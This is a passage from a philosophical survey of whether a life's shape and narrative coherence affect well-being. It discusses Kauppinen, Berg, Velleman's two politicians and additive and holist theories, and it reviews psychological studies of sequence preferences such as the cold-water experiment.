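In *Meaningfulness and Time*, Kauppinen tries to show that it matters how a person's activities build on one another, but not in what order good and bad times come. He describes four lives. James, a night janitor, sees drug dealers shoot each other during a deal, takes ten million dollars from the scene, and spends the next decade enjoying Manhattan's nightlife. Maria grows up poor, looks after her family, gets a job as a laboratory assistant, and becomes a professor after a breakthrough in synthesising proteins. Harry enjoys his father's wealth until the police catch his father running a pyramid scheme, and Harry ends up as a night janitor. Joan, a privileged and successful doctor, founds a clinic for the poor in Africa. Soldiers destroy it, and she ends up in a badly paid night job treating refugees.

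Kauppinen stipulates that James and Maria have the same pattern of rising well-being, and that Harry and Joan have the same falling pattern. All four lives have the same total well-being. He ranks Maria's life first, then Joan's, James's and Harry's. A rule based only on well-being scores can't rank Maria above James, and one based only on improvement can't rank Joan above him.

The ranking doesn't show that order counts for nothing, since improvement could still be a benefit, just a smaller one than doing something worthwhile. Glasgow allows that improvement may be only one factor. Readers may also admire Joan for helping people and mistake that admiration for a judgment that her life went well for her. Kauppinen asks them to set aside the benefits to other people, but his theory makes the value of her goals part of what is good for her, so those benefits are hard to separate from her own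 good.

His explanation is that Maria's and Joan's lives are more meaningful. On his account, a life is meaningful to the degree that it would be appropriate for the person to feel fulfilled by it and for others to admire it. A project adds meaning if its goal is valuable, the person has made it her own, it draws on her abilities, she would be hard to replace in it, and she succeeds and changes for the better. A life as a whole gains meaning from what Kauppinen calls *Coherence*. A life is more coherent the more its earlier activities help the later ones, by leading the person to choose better goals, pursue them more skilfully or achieve more.

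He compares this with other shapes a life could take. A lecturer who moves from one temporary post to the next may do valuable work every year and still be right to feel that her life is going nowhere. Someone who switches careers every few years and takes nothing from one to the next has plenty of variety, but for the latest career, the earlier ones might as well not have happened. Kauppinen also rejects the life devoted to a single goal, such as finding a cure for breast cancer. Everything in it depends on success, and if success comes well before death, the person has nothing left to do. Friends and lovers also have to fit around the goal.

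According to Coherence, years of preparation can be worthwhile even if they don't achieve their original goal. A musician who never gets into an orchestra may have spent her practice time well if it later makes her a good teacher, even though she never intended to teach. Harry's years of parties don't contribute to anything later in this way, although he enjoyed them more than most musicians enjoy practicing scales.

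Kauppinen's *The Narrative Calculus* turns these ideas into something closer to a formula. An event's contribution to a person's life story is the product of how much it advances her present or future goals, how valuable those goals are, and how far she deserves success through the use of her abilities:

narrative value = contribution × value of the goal × desert

Suppose contribution runs from −1 to 1, the value of a goal from 0 to 10, and desert from 0 to 1. The politician's years of toil might get him halfway to an office worth 8, which he might deserve to degree 0.9, so the toil scores 0.5 × 8 × 0.9 = 3.6. In the lottery version, the toil contributes nothing to what follows, so it scores zero. Buying the ticket gets him all the way to a comfortable retirement, but if that goal is worth only 3 and he deserves it to degree 0.05, the purchase adds only 1 × 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The election therefore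 scores higher, which matches Velleman's judgement. The rising and falling lives can't be scored until we know what happened in them. If early struggles had nothing to do with later success, the rising life would be no better than the falling one.

Because the factors multiply, a brilliant and successful campaign to count blades of grass is worth almost nothing. Desert also makes setbacks worse, so someone who prepares well for something has more to gain from success and more to lose from failure. Kauppinen thinks a meteor that hits a mathematician's house just before she solves a problem harms her more if she has used all her intelligence than if she has barely tried. On these figures, a setback that undid half the politician's progress would be worth −3.6, and a setback of the same size for a lazy rival who deserved office to degree 0.1 would be worth −0.4.

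The figures in this example are invented, and Kauppinen offers no way of finding the real ones. He grants that there is "no algorithm for assigning values" and that he is leaving out other factors, such as how central a goal is to the person. He isn't sure how to measure one event's contribution to a goal, because philosophers don't agree on when one event causes another. So the formula can explain why someone might prefer the election, but it rarely settles a close comparison. He also doesn't think narrative value is all there is to well-being. In *Meaningfulness and Time*, he suggests that happiness and meaning are both good in themselves, and that a comfortable life with little meaning can be better overall than a short, meaningful one. Weighing happiness against meaning requires a further judgment.

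### Which connections make a better story

Kauppinen, like Velleman, is a narrativist: he thinks lives are better for the people living them when events connect as they do in a certain kind of story. Narrativists need to say which connections they mean, because not all connections make a life better. If a stupid remark you made years ago gets you fired today, your past and present are connected, but as Kauppinen says, you are no better off than if you had lost the job for some other reason.

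In *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?*, Berg identifies four features that narrativists have recommended. The events of a life can cause one another, its activities can express the same values, effort can lead to a resolution, and the whole life can form a single story or quest. Narrativists disagree about the last. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a good life as a quest, but Velleman has since rejected the idea that a life needs that kind of unity.

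Berg thinks that people who follow this advice would often live worse. She imagines Michael, a middle-school science teacher deciding how to spend his free time. He could tutor high-school students or work at a soup kitchen, read about bioethics or read graphic novels, and join a chemistry group or a kickball team. If he wants his life to fit together, he has a reason to choose the option closest to his job every time, which would leave him with a narrow life. Berg also imagines Tasha, a consultant who has become so good at bowling that a coach suggests she turn professional. Doing so would complete the story of her hard work, but she might be happier if she kept her friends and her job and bowled for fun. Berg sees nothing wrong with leaving the story unfinished.

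Berg concludes that narrativists face a dilemma, which she adapts from John Christman's criticism of a related theory of personal identity. If they insist on tight connections, they have to judge many good lives to be poor ones. If they count looser connections, almost any life qualifies, and the theory adds nothing to what others already say about enjoyment and success.

Kauppinen, in *Better Life Stories Make Better Lives*, replies that Michael's case shows only that trying to live a good story is a bad way to make decisions. Most hedonists wouldn't abandon hedonism on learning that people who constantly chase pleasure end up with less of it. He then gives three principles of his own, all of which apply when other things are equal:

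- It is better if later success comes about because of earlier efforts, even if those efforts failed at the time.
- It is better to keep a worthwhile commitment than to switch to something else that would defeat the purpose of what one has already done.
- It is better to have several worthwhile projects that support one another than to have only one.

The last principle answers much of Berg's worry about narrowness, since it gives Michael a reason to try kickball. The principle about commitments is more controversial. Kauppinen illustrates it with the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's example of a couple who have spent years building up an unusual family restaurant. Selling it to a chain would make them financially secure, but they had set out to create an alternative to chains. The same reasoning led him to claim in *Meaningfulness and Time* that someone who has studied philosophy for twelve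 years could rationally prefer working as a philosopher to a somewhat more satisfying life as a lifeguard, because those years would otherwise be wasted.

Economists call spending that nobody can recover a *sunk cost*, and they usually advise people to ignore it. Kauppinen agrees that it is irrational to pay more to fix a worthless car because you have already spent a lot on it. But he thinks personal projects are different, since what a person does next can affect whether her earlier efforts achieved anything, whereas no repair will get the money back. Berg denies that this gives people much reason to continue a project. One of her characters loses interest in Albania after years of reading about it, and she thinks he should spend a free holiday in Argentina instead, as he would prefer. Hardly anyone would disagree, but the lifeguard's case is less clear. It depends on how much twelve wasted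 years matter compared with a more satisfying future.

In *The Narrative Calculus*, Kauppinen largely lets people decide how much weight to give their past and how much to give their future. Some people care about their lives as wholes, and others care mainly about what is still to come. But he thinks that the more strongly someone's memories, character and concerns connect her to her earlier self, the more weight her past should have. This fits the way people feel about projects they no longer recognise as their own. Kauppinen accepts that, on his view, two people with the same past and the same options could have different reasons, and that the best choice for someone focused on the future can change simply because time has passed.

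Berg also compares whole lives. Andy starts work on the docks, rises to lead the national longshoremen's union and helps to pass a workers' rights bill. Crystal wants to try everything once, and works as a social worker, a barista and a car salesperson. Berg thinks that neither life is clearly better, but that narrativists would have to prefer Andy's.

Kauppinen objects that the two lives differ in too many ways for the comparison to test any one difference. He proposes comparing two versions of Crystal who do the same jobs equally well. Coherent Crystal's time as a social worker helps her understand her customers at the café, and later helps her judge when not to push a car sale. Scattered Crystal does just as well through natural talent, but nothing she learns in one job makes any difference in the next. Kauppinen thinks Coherent Crystal is clearly better off.

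His method is better than Berg's, but the example isn't as clean as he intends. He says that Scattered Crystal completely forgets each subject she studies, which sounds like a medical problem, and readers may feel sorry for her for that reason. The test would be fairer if she remembered everything but never found a use for it. Her life might still seem a little worse then, but it is harder to be confident, and the example doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to affect anyone's choices.

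### People who don't see their lives as stories

The philosopher Galen Strawson argued in "Against Narrativity" (2004) that people can live good lives without thinking of them as stories. He said he experiences his own life as a series of largely separate episodes. His example would be a serious problem for the view that living well requires people to narrate their lives to themselves.

Kauppinen replies that it doesn't. He distinguishes the view that telling a coherent story about one's life is good for one from the view that the connections between the parts of a life are themselves good, whether or not anyone describes them. If what Strawson learned in one decade improved his work in the next, his life was coherent in the relevant sense even if he never thought about it. Some philosophers do hold that telling the story helps, but mainly because it supports other goods, such as a sense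 of one's own worth. Kauppinen thinks it can also do harm, and mentions Flaubert's Madame Bovary, whose romantic ideas about how her life should go end in disaster.

This deals with people who don't notice the connections in their lives. But if people's projects really are unconnected, Kauppinen has to say that something is missing from their lives, even if they are happy and successful. Strawson could fairly reply that he doesn't miss it. Kauppinen wouldn't find that decisive, because he thinks people can be wrong about how meaningful their lives are, but the reply does mean that his argument depends on cases like the two Crystals.

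A related objection is that every life allows many true stories, so no story can determine how good it is. The narrator of Jean-Paul Sartre's novel *Nausea* makes a version of this point when he says that days simply follow one another and that people impose beginnings and endings when they talk about them. Kauppinen answers that he is interested in the events themselves, which come before anyone selects among them. Whether a politician's campaigning helped him win office doesn't depend on who writes his biography. This is a good answer for Kauppinen's own theory, which relies on causes and goals. It would be less convincing for a theory that relied on themes, since a biographer has much more freedom to decide what a life was about.

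### Good stories and good lives

Another worry is that a life that makes a better story may not be better for the person living it. The hedonist Feldman suggests that people who prefer the rising life may see a kind of beauty or fitness in it, which would not benefit the person even if it were a merit of the life. Hamlet's life, for example, makes a great play, but few people would wish it on a friend. Fletcher quotes Rosati's remark that many lives that make excellent stories are ones no one would rationally want to live.

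Narrativists agree and use the point in their own defence. If people were confusing the two kinds of merit, they would envy tragic heroes. Kauppinen adds that a life that went from one success to another would make a dull film but be very good to live. On his view, failure and hardship don't make a life better merely by making it more dramatic.

These replies show that narrativists don't value just anything that makes a story entertaining, but their preference for earned success may still be partly aesthetic, since an audience may enjoy seeing effort rewarded just as it enjoys suspense. Kauppinen's theory makes this suspicion harder to dismiss because it explains meaning partly through admiration, and people also admire things that do no good to anyone, such as a perfectly executed robbery in a film. He would say that only valuable goals merit the relevant kind of admiration, but his theory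 would still need a further step to show that what is admirable in a person's life is also good for her.

He offers a test for that step. When he imagines someone he cares about, and keeps in mind that the totals are equal, he still wants that person to have the rising life with its earned success. Wanting something for a person's sake is a good sign that one thinks it benefits them. It isn't proof, since parents also want their children to be impressive and may not always know which wish they are acting on.

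Kauppinen admits that he can't say much to someone who doesn't share the reaction. He points out that hedonists are in a similar position when someone asks why pleasure is good. They can say that people are conscious beings and that pleasure is what makes experience go well. He says that people are also agents, who make plans and carry them out over many years, and that it matters to agents' lives whether those plans succeed.

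## Can the value of a life still be a sum?

Someone who thinks a life is worth the sum of its moments can agree with Kauppinen that people care whether their plans succeed. She might say that people who prefer the rising life have tacitly assumed it has a higher total, or that they want something that usually comes with a rise. She might also accept that success redeems earlier effort, and include this in the scores for particular moments. Velleman's two politicians are the hardest case for all these replies. Both toil for two periods at level 3 and then live for two at level 8, but one rises by winning an election and the other by winning the lottery.

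### Are the totals really equal?

Feldman defends a form of hedonism in which the pleasure that counts is being pleased about something. He argues in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004) that the shape of a life is no threat to this view. If the people living the rising and falling lives notice the trend, one will probably take pleasure in it and the other will regret it. The scores might then be (2, 5, 7, 9) for the rising life and (8, 5, 3, 1) for the falling one, so the rising life has the higher total, 23 to 17. If they never notice, Feldman finds it implausible that the shape made any difference to how well their lives went.

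In an intermediate case, however, a man might notice that his life is improving and be glad of it, yet be no happier overall than his counterpart because his knees hurt. That is closer to what Velleman asks readers to imagine. The claim that an unnoticed shape can't matter will mainly persuade people who already think that well-being depends on experience.

Dorsey thinks the order of good and bad times in a life can matter even if the person doesn't suffer from remembering better ones. He compares O. J. Simpson, the American football star who ended up in prison, with an invented mirror image called J. O. Nospmis. She goes to prison at twenty-five for armed robbery, starts coaching troubled teenagers after her release, and becomes a celebrated basketball coach and broadcaster. Dorsey supposes that Simpson has a gift for letting go of the past, so he hates being in jail but doesn't suffer from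 having once been better off. Dorsey still thinks that Nospmis's life has something good in it that Simpson's lacks.

A desire theorist could say that Nospmis wanted her life to improve. Bruckner, in *The Shape of a Life and Desire Satisfaction*, argues that such a theory can explain all the value that philosophers have found in certain shapes, and that the same shape can be good for one person and bad for another. Dorsey answers that Nospmis's turnaround would still count in her favour even if she had wanted to get out of prison and to coach well but had never thought about the direction of her life. The desire theorist could then appeal only to her wish to coach well, which probably explains why her success was good for her, but not why it was better because it came after prison.

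Feldman also tries to explain why people go wrong. One suggestion is that they confuse the pleasure of contemplating a life with the pleasure of living it. Another, more sympathetic to the intuition, is that some things may be more worthy of pleasure than others, and a rising life may be one of them. Being pleased with such a life would then be better for a person than being equally pleased with something less worthy.

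This last idea could give the two politicians' lives different totals. Suppose both are equally pleased with how things turned out, but earned success is more worthy of pleasure than luck. The election winner's later years might then score 9 each and the lottery winner's 8. But on this version of hedonism, how good a pleasant evening is for someone depends on what they were doing ten years earlier. The value of a life is still a sum, but we can't work out the scores without knowing about the person's past.

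### What people want from a rising life

Hersch and Weltman (2025), in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, accept that people can reasonably prefer a life that improves over time, but deny that the improvement itself makes it better. They compare two versions of Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and ages backwards. Forwards Button ages normally and scores 2 in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 in young adulthood, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age. Backwards Button goes through the same stages with the same scores in reverse order. Each life totals 52, and they think it makes sense to regard the two as equally good.

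At any given age, it would be nicer to be Forwards Button, because he always has better things ahead of him and his worst times are behind him. People care about both. Many would rather have had a very bad day yesterday than have a fairly bad one tomorrow. But neither preference is about the slope of a whole life. If Backwards Button's fortunes turned around in middle age, he would get the better future he wanted, and his life would be V-shaped.

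People also want as much well-being as they can get, and this too can look like a preference for rising lives. Suppose the person living the falling life (8, 6, 4, 2) could switch to the rising life (2, 4, 6, 8) halfway through. His total would be 8 + 6 + 6 + 8 = 28 instead of 20. Someone who switched the other way would get 2 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 12. So moving onto the rising path is always better, but only because the total is higher.

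*It's Not the Slope that Matters* also tests whether anyone values the slope itself. A genie offers to change history so that your last five years, which were full of suffering, were happy instead. If you are happy now, accepting would flatten an upward slope, and it would be strange to refuse for that reason. Glasgow can also say you should accept, because he values a slope less than the well-being needed to flatten it. Hersch and Weltman reply that total well-being alone then seems to explain why you should accept.

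Their explanation works well for someone in the middle of a life, but less well for Velleman's politician, who doesn't know his own age. He can't tell which parts of his life are ahead of him, yet Velleman thinks he would still choose the success that comes at the end of a climb.

Backwards Button is also an awkward example for lives that include preparation. He can be a great actor in his first years, but he can't have worked towards becoming one. Hersch and Weltman suggest that readers who find this a problem should imagine him meditating or teaching children instead, and in those lives the order does seem to matter little. An apprenticeship and a career can't be swapped so easily, because the career would no longer be what the apprenticeship led to.

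None of the three wishes distinguishes the election from the lottery, because at every age the two politicians have equally good prospects, equally bad memories and equal totals. Hersch and Weltman could accept this. They argue only against the claim that an upward slope makes a life better, and Velleman doesn't think the slope alone makes the election life better either. Hersch and Weltman rely on their earlier theory of momentary well-being to account for the link between the toil and the office.

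### When is a shape good for someone?

If the shape of a life benefits a person, there ought to be some time at which it benefits her. In *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, Campbell tries to find that time. His answer depends on whether the shape is the curve of basic goods, such as happiness, knowledge and achievement, or the curve of momentary well-being, which includes everything that is good or bad for her at each moment.

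Campbell thinks a decline in basic goods may well be bad for someone at every moment of her life. If we knew that a happy child would grow steadily less happy until she died, we could sensibly call her unfortunate already, though only in this respect. He expects the effect to be small compared with that of her present happiness. If the effect lowers the falling life's well-being by half a point in each stretch and raises the rising life's by the same amount, the totals are 18 and 22. A sum of momentary well-being can therefore reflect this kind of shape.

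A sum of momentary well-being can't include value that comes from the shape of the well-being curve itself. Campbell imagines Zack, who believes that it is very good for a person to have exactly the same curve of momentary well-being as Charlie Chaplin. Suppose Chaplin's curve was (5, 6, 7, 8), and having it was worth one point to him in old age. If that point is added to the 8, his last score was 9, so he didn't have that curve. If the 8 already includes the point, his last score was 8 partly because it was 8, which is circular.

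The remaining option is that the curve benefits him, but not at any time. Campbell finds this barely intelligible. Suppose a reliable friend wrote to tell you that you had suffered a serious harm of this timeless kind. You would realise that it isn't bad for you now, wasn't yesterday, and won't be at any later moment. After a while you might stop minding, which Campbell takes as a reason to doubt that it is a harm.

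The note wouldn't reassure Velleman. He holds that people care about their whole lives as well as each moment, and someone who learned that her life's work had come to nothing would hardly be comforted to hear that this hadn't spoiled any particular day. Still, Campbell's puzzle about Chaplin gives anyone who believes in valuable shapes a good reason to say what they are shapes of.

The two politicians have the same curve of basic goods, unless an earned victory is a better basic good than a lottery win. But an example Campbell uses to support a looser idea of a moment does apply to them. Two law students are working equally hard under equal stress, but one will qualify and the other will fail and gain nothing from the attempt. Campbell thinks the second student is already worse off, because she is wasting her time, money and effort. If so, the politician who later wins the lottery was worse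 off during his years of toil than the one who later wins office, so their scores were never equal.

### Letting the past count

Hersch and Weltman want the sum to have room for achievement, but they don't want tomorrow's events to change how well off anyone is today. Their 2022 theory divides momentary well-being into three parts:

- *Discrete* well-being is what a moment contains taken by itself, such as its pleasures.
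- *Retrospective* well-being is the value the present has in light of what came before.
- *Expectational* well-being is the value the present has in light of what the person expects, or could reasonably expect, to happen.

They illustrate this with an actor, Val, who works in obscurity from 1980 to 2004 and wins an Academy Award in 2005. From then on, Val is someone who has been recognised after twenty-five years of obscurity, and this raises the score for each later moment for as long as the award matters to Val's life. Val doesn't have to think about the past for this to happen, as long as someone could see the present in that light. If Val does reminisce and enjoys it, the enjoyment counts as discrete well-being. The scores for the years of obscurity don't change.

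The value of preparation depends on expectations, much as the value of success depends on the past. Kauppinen thinks an athlete's painful training adds to her life if she goes on to win and detracts from it if she loses. Hersch and Weltman say the training is good for her while she is doing it, as long as she can reasonably expect it to help. They compare this to investments, which people price by their expected earnings. It would be unfair to fire a banker for sound investments that failed through bad luck.

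Now suppose that both politicians had an equally reasonable hope of office, worth one point in each period of toil, and that an earned victory adds one point to each later period. The election life then scores (4, 4, 9, 9), a total of 26, and the lottery life scores (4, 4, 8, 8), a total of 24. Hersch and Weltman would say that Velleman wrongly assumed he could change the story without changing the scores. For the same reason, they think that if rising lives really are better, nobody can turn a rising life into a falling one and keep its total the same.

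Hersch and Weltman admit that their theory has a drawback. Dorsey describes a physicist, Albert, who dies a year before completing his life's research. His student Joan finishes it for his sake, and Dorsey thinks this makes Albert's life better. Hersch and Weltman can give Albert credit for having trained students who were likely to finish the work. But if a freak accident had stopped Joan, they would have to say that Albert's life was no worse for it. They suspect that people who disagree are thinking of the research's value to the world.

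It is also doubtful whether the theory keeps moments as separate as they claim. They say that Val's score in 2005 depends only on the present, because it is a present fact that Val toiled in the past. But every past event leaves behind a present fact that it happened, so a rule that allows these facts excludes nothing about the past. They compare this to judging that today's painting is better than yesterday's. Someone makes that judgment today, but it is still partly about yesterday's painting.

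Another difficulty is that retrospective well-being builds up over time. If Val had won in 1990, the award would have had fifteen more years to raise the scores. If a politician won office on the last day of his life, having earned it would add almost nothing to his life's value, unless the score for that one day were enormous. Velleman's view doesn't have this problem, because how much the toil matters needn't depend on how long the person lives afterwards. Hersch and Weltman could set the numbers differently for late successes, but they would need a reason beyond getting the right answer.

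### Letting the future count

Dorsey lets both the past and the future affect the scores. He thinks an upward slope is valuable only as a sign, usually of success in a long-term project. He compares Jack McKeon, a baseball manager who won the World Series in his seventies, with John Riggins, a football player whose greatest success came at thirty-three. Riggins's life peaked much earlier, but Dorsey doesn't think this is a reason to prefer McKeon's, because both men had excellent careers and footballers peak young.

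On this view, what matters is how events fit into a person's projects, and Dorsey argues that this can affect how good the events are for her when they happen. Being handed the Heisman Trophy, the prize for the best player in college football, might be good for someone who had just wandered into the theatre, but Dorsey thinks the moment would be better for a player who had worked towards it for years. Anyone who agrees can reject Velleman's assumption that relations between events never affect momentary well-being.

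With the same invented points as before, the election life might then score (4, 4, 9, 9) and the lottery life (3, 3, 8, 8), for totals of 26 and 22. Velleman could keep both lives at 22 and say that the election life is worth 4 more as a whole. Dorsey points out that the two approaches can rank every life in the same way and lead to the same choices. He concludes that we can't use judgments about the shape of a life to decide whether the additive view is true.

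Brown replies that Dorsey hasn't yet defended the additive view. If earned success can raise the scores for particular moments, it might also add value directly to the life as a whole, in which case the election life would be worth more than its 26 points. The additive view rules out any such extra value. Brown considers a reasonable argument for this, that adding the success again would be double-counting if the moments' scores already reflect it. But the argument works only if those scores can reflect all of the success's value.

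He thinks they can't do so without letting later events change how well off someone was earlier. The Heisman example relies on the player's past, but success is also supposed to redeem earlier effort. Brown imagines that the winner behaves so badly at a party a year later that he loses all his friends. Dorsey might then have to say that the winner was much less well off on the night of the award than he seemed. Brown finds this hard to believe, because it would mean that nobody could know how well off anyone was on a given day until that person's life was over, or perhaps even later.

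Campbell's law student makes the idea look more natural than the party does, since losing friends through arrogance doesn't undo a football career, and Dorsey is mainly interested in whether projects succeed. People do tell each other that they are wasting their time, and whether they are right can depend on what happens next year. But it would be odd to tell a contented student that she is having a bad day because of an exam she will fail in three years. Brown can say that both remarks are really about the whole period of study, and that only the whole period goes worse because of the failure.

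Brown's other objection concerns the equal totals. Either Velleman's scores of 22 include the value of earned success or they don't. If they do, the additive view makes the two lives equally good, and the intuition that started the argument is false. If they don't, the lives didn't have equal totals, and there was no puzzle to explain. Hersch and Weltman readily choose the second answer.

Brown considers the reply that the lives are equal only before anyone adjusts the scores for the relations between events. He objects that people who respond to the example aren't thinking of unadjusted scores, and that describing the example this way assumes what Dorsey wants to show. But the example doesn't need scores. We can describe two men who eat the same meals, have the same worries and enjoy their last decades equally, but only one of whom reached his goal. Most people who prefer the election will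 still prefer it, without having to decide whether the difference belongs to a day or to a life.

### Only whole lives

Bramble, who accepts only lifetime well-being, would leave out the days altogether. In *Précis of The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble says that a report of having had a good day can be true only as a metaphor, like saying that a car is doing well after a service.

Bramble claims that if well-being at a time mattered in its own right, a person's overall good fortune would be the value of her life plus the value of each second of it, which would count the same goods many times over. Rosati, in *The Normative Significance of Temporal Well-Being*, considers this the more important of Bramble's two arguments. Bradley answers that someone who thinks well-being at a time matters in its own right needn't add all of these values together, because only what he calls the basics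 go into the total.

Bradley also asks why pleasures would make a life better if they had no value themselves. He thinks that treating the value of whole lives as basic gives strange results if one person could split into two. Suppose A enjoys 10 units of pleasure and then divides into B and C, who enjoy 10 each. On one theory of what people are, there were two people all along, who shared the time before the split. Each life is then worth 20, and adding them gives 40, although only 30 units of pleasure occurred, because A's 10 units are counted twice.

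Bramble's view rules out the usual way of stating the problem. If nobody has a level of well-being at any moment, then the politicians can't have had the same level at every moment, so he calls the question of whether rising lives are better ill-conceived. But as Bradley notes, we can still ask in Bramble's terms whether the things that improve a life improve it more when they come later. We can also ask whether a pleasant retirement adds more to a life when the person has earned it. A hedonist like Bramble will probably say no to this second question, but denying that there are good days doesn't support that answer.

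### What remains of the dispute

If there were no limits on how to score a moment, any theory of a life's value could be made additive. Someone who thinks the election life is worth 26 could give each of its four periods 6.5. Velleman rejected a version of this method. Dorsey says he isn't using it, because he starts with how good each event was for the person, given its place in her projects, and works up to the total. So the additive view is a substantive claim only if something besides the total limits the scores.

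Raibley lists three commitments that additive theories typically share: moments explain the value of lives rather than the reverse, a moment's score depends only on what happens at that moment, and the order of the scores doesn't matter when we combine them. Dorsey rejects only the second, which in Raibley's view makes him a holist in one respect. Hersch and Weltman claim to keep all three, but whether they do depends on whether having toiled is a fact about the present.

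Bradley instead adds up "basics", which can be as complicated as a theory requires, and some could last for decades. Winning office after twenty years of trying might be a single basic good worth 4, in addition to the 22 points of ordinary daily goods. The life would then be worth 26, which is the sum of its basics but not of its days, because no day contains the achievement. This fits Velleman's claim that a life's value isn't the sum of the value of its days, and Feldman's claim that it is a sum.

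On all of these views except the plain sum, the scores depend on the story. Velleman claimed that the value of a life is strongly irreducible, meaning that nobody could calculate it from a list of scores without knowing what happened. Dorsey can calculate it from his list, but only because he needed to know what happened to write the list. The same is true of Hersch and Weltman, except that they never have to change an entry later.

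Including these facts makes the additive view less able to help the woman of forty decide whether to continue something she began at twenty. On the plain sum, changing course was worth 110 points and continuing 100. On Hersch and Weltman's version, she can still look only at the remaining years, but if she continues, success might make them worth 115, because they would include the value of having seen the project through. On Dorsey's, some of the extra value might go to her twenties and thirties. Either way, she can't decide without knowing how much it is worth to have finished what she started, and she can't get that from any version of the sum.

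## How do people judge whole lives in experiments?

Velleman guessed that most people would prefer a life that improves to one that gets worse, and the philosophers who followed him have mostly relied on their own reactions to invented lives. Psychologists have asked larger groups similar questions, but usually about smaller experiences, such as a minute of pain or a pair of dinners.

### Adding years to a life

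Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, came closest to the philosophers' question. In three studies, they asked people to rate how desirable different lives were. People rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly higher than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The psychologists named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at twenty-four. People also rated a terrible life higher when some moderately bad years were added. The psychologists named this the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian novelist who survived the Soviet labour camps.

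Adding up the moments would give the opposite ranking. For example, a wonderful life of forty years at level 9 totals 360, and ten more years at level 6 raise the total to 420. A terrible life of forty years at level −9 totals −360, and ten more years at level −4 lower it to −400.

People might have been judging by the average instead, since the extra years lower the average of the wonderful life from 9 to 8.4 and raise that of the terrible one from −9 to −8. But Diener and colleagues found that milder years had a weaker effect in the middle of a life than at the end, and the position of a year doesn't affect the average. So people do seem to give endings extra weight, as Fletcher thinks they should. They also paid little attention to how long the lives lasted, which Fletcher doesn't recommend.

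People probably would not act on these ratings. Few people who had enjoyed forty wonderful years would rather die than have ten more that were merely pleasant. Participants may have thought they were being asked how good the life was while it lasted.

### Choosing more pain

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) treated it as a logical principle that adding moments of misery should make an experience worse and adding moments of pleasure should make it better. Kahneman and his colleagues then tested whether people would break this rule when choosing for themselves.

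Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had thirty-two male students hold one hand in 14 °C water for sixty seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for sixty seconds, then kept it there for thirty more while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant but less so. On a scale from 0 to 14, their discomfort averaged about 8.4 after sixty seconds in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 points during the extra thirty seconds. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

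The milder ending seems to explain the choice. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the longer trial, while the other eleven students split almost evenly. On average, the students judged the difference in duration correctly, but it had little to do with their choices. After comparing the durations, one muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." When the experimenters repeated the study without asking for continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

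Kahneman and colleagues think people judge an episode roughly by averaging its worst moment and its last. In a study by Carol Varey and Kahneman, people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only added five minutes of discomfort. The average of the worst and last ratings is 6 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter one. Similarly, the pain at the worst and last moments of a colonoscopy predicted how patients later judged it, while its length, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, didn't.

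The experimenters called the students' choice a mistake. They doubted that any student offered a dry towel after sixty seconds would have preferred to keep a hand in the water.

### Saving the best for last

Adding years to a life or seconds to an experience changes the total as well as the ending. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, kept the events the same and changed only their order. They offered 95 Harvard undergraduates a hypothetical choice between a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek restaurant, and 86% preferred the French. Of those who did, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they had to schedule both dinners, a month apart, 57% put the French dinner last.

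Loewenstein and Prelec also asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to imagine scheduling two weekend visits, one to an irritating aunt who cooks badly and the other to former colleagues they liked a lot. If the visits were this weekend and next, 90% chose to see the aunt first. If one visit was this weekend and the other in 26 weeks, only 52% did. If the visits were 26 and 27 weeks away, 83% did.

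These answers don't fit a rule that simply gives more weight to later times. If each weekend counted for more than the one before, people should have been at least as keen to see the aunt first with a gap of 26 weeks as with a shorter one. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people care about improvement when they see events as parts of one sequence, which is easier when the events are close together. People might see a whole life as a sequence too, but a preference that fades over six months is weak evidence about how they judge eighty years.

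Using the same two weekends doesn't guarantee the same total well-being either. Someone who sees the aunt first gets the dread over with and can look forward to seeing friends. People also get used to their circumstances, so a series of improvements may feel like a series of gains. If people prefer improvement because they expect these feelings, they are choosing the option with more pleasure, as Feldman suspects they do when they compare lives. But Loewenstein and Prelec allow that people may see a declining series as a list of losses without predicting how it would feel. Someone who judges a life by adding up its moments would call that an illusion, while Glasgow, who thinks decline is bad in itself, could say that these people had noticed something true.

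The preference is also less general than it first appeared. Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Negative Time Preference*, reported that most people find a worsening series close to the least attractive pattern. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, suspected that asking people to choose between a rising series and a falling one draws their attention to the trend. So they asked 100 people waiting for jury duty in Pittsburgh to distribute 30 films, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. The most common answer was to spread them roughly evenly. Only 20% saved more massages for later, and 34% took more early. Ninety students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did much the same with 20 events over five years.

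Studies of money also give mixed results. Frederick and Loewenstein mention an earlier study in which 83% of people preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000, even though someone with the falling salary could save the extra money from the early years, spend it later, and keep the interest. But *Better is worse, worse is better* describes a classroom survey in which most students preferred receiving 300 yuan in 26 weeks and 200 yuan in 52 weeks to receiving the 200 yuan first. According to *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, the preference for rising payments is stronger for large sums than for small ones, and stronger for wages than for rent or lottery winnings. It is weaker among people who know more about finance.

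The difference between wages and lottery winnings resembles the one between Velleman's two politicians. People may want a rise more when it can reflect their own efforts, or they may just be used to wages that go up over time.

### Is the preference for a rising life a mistake?

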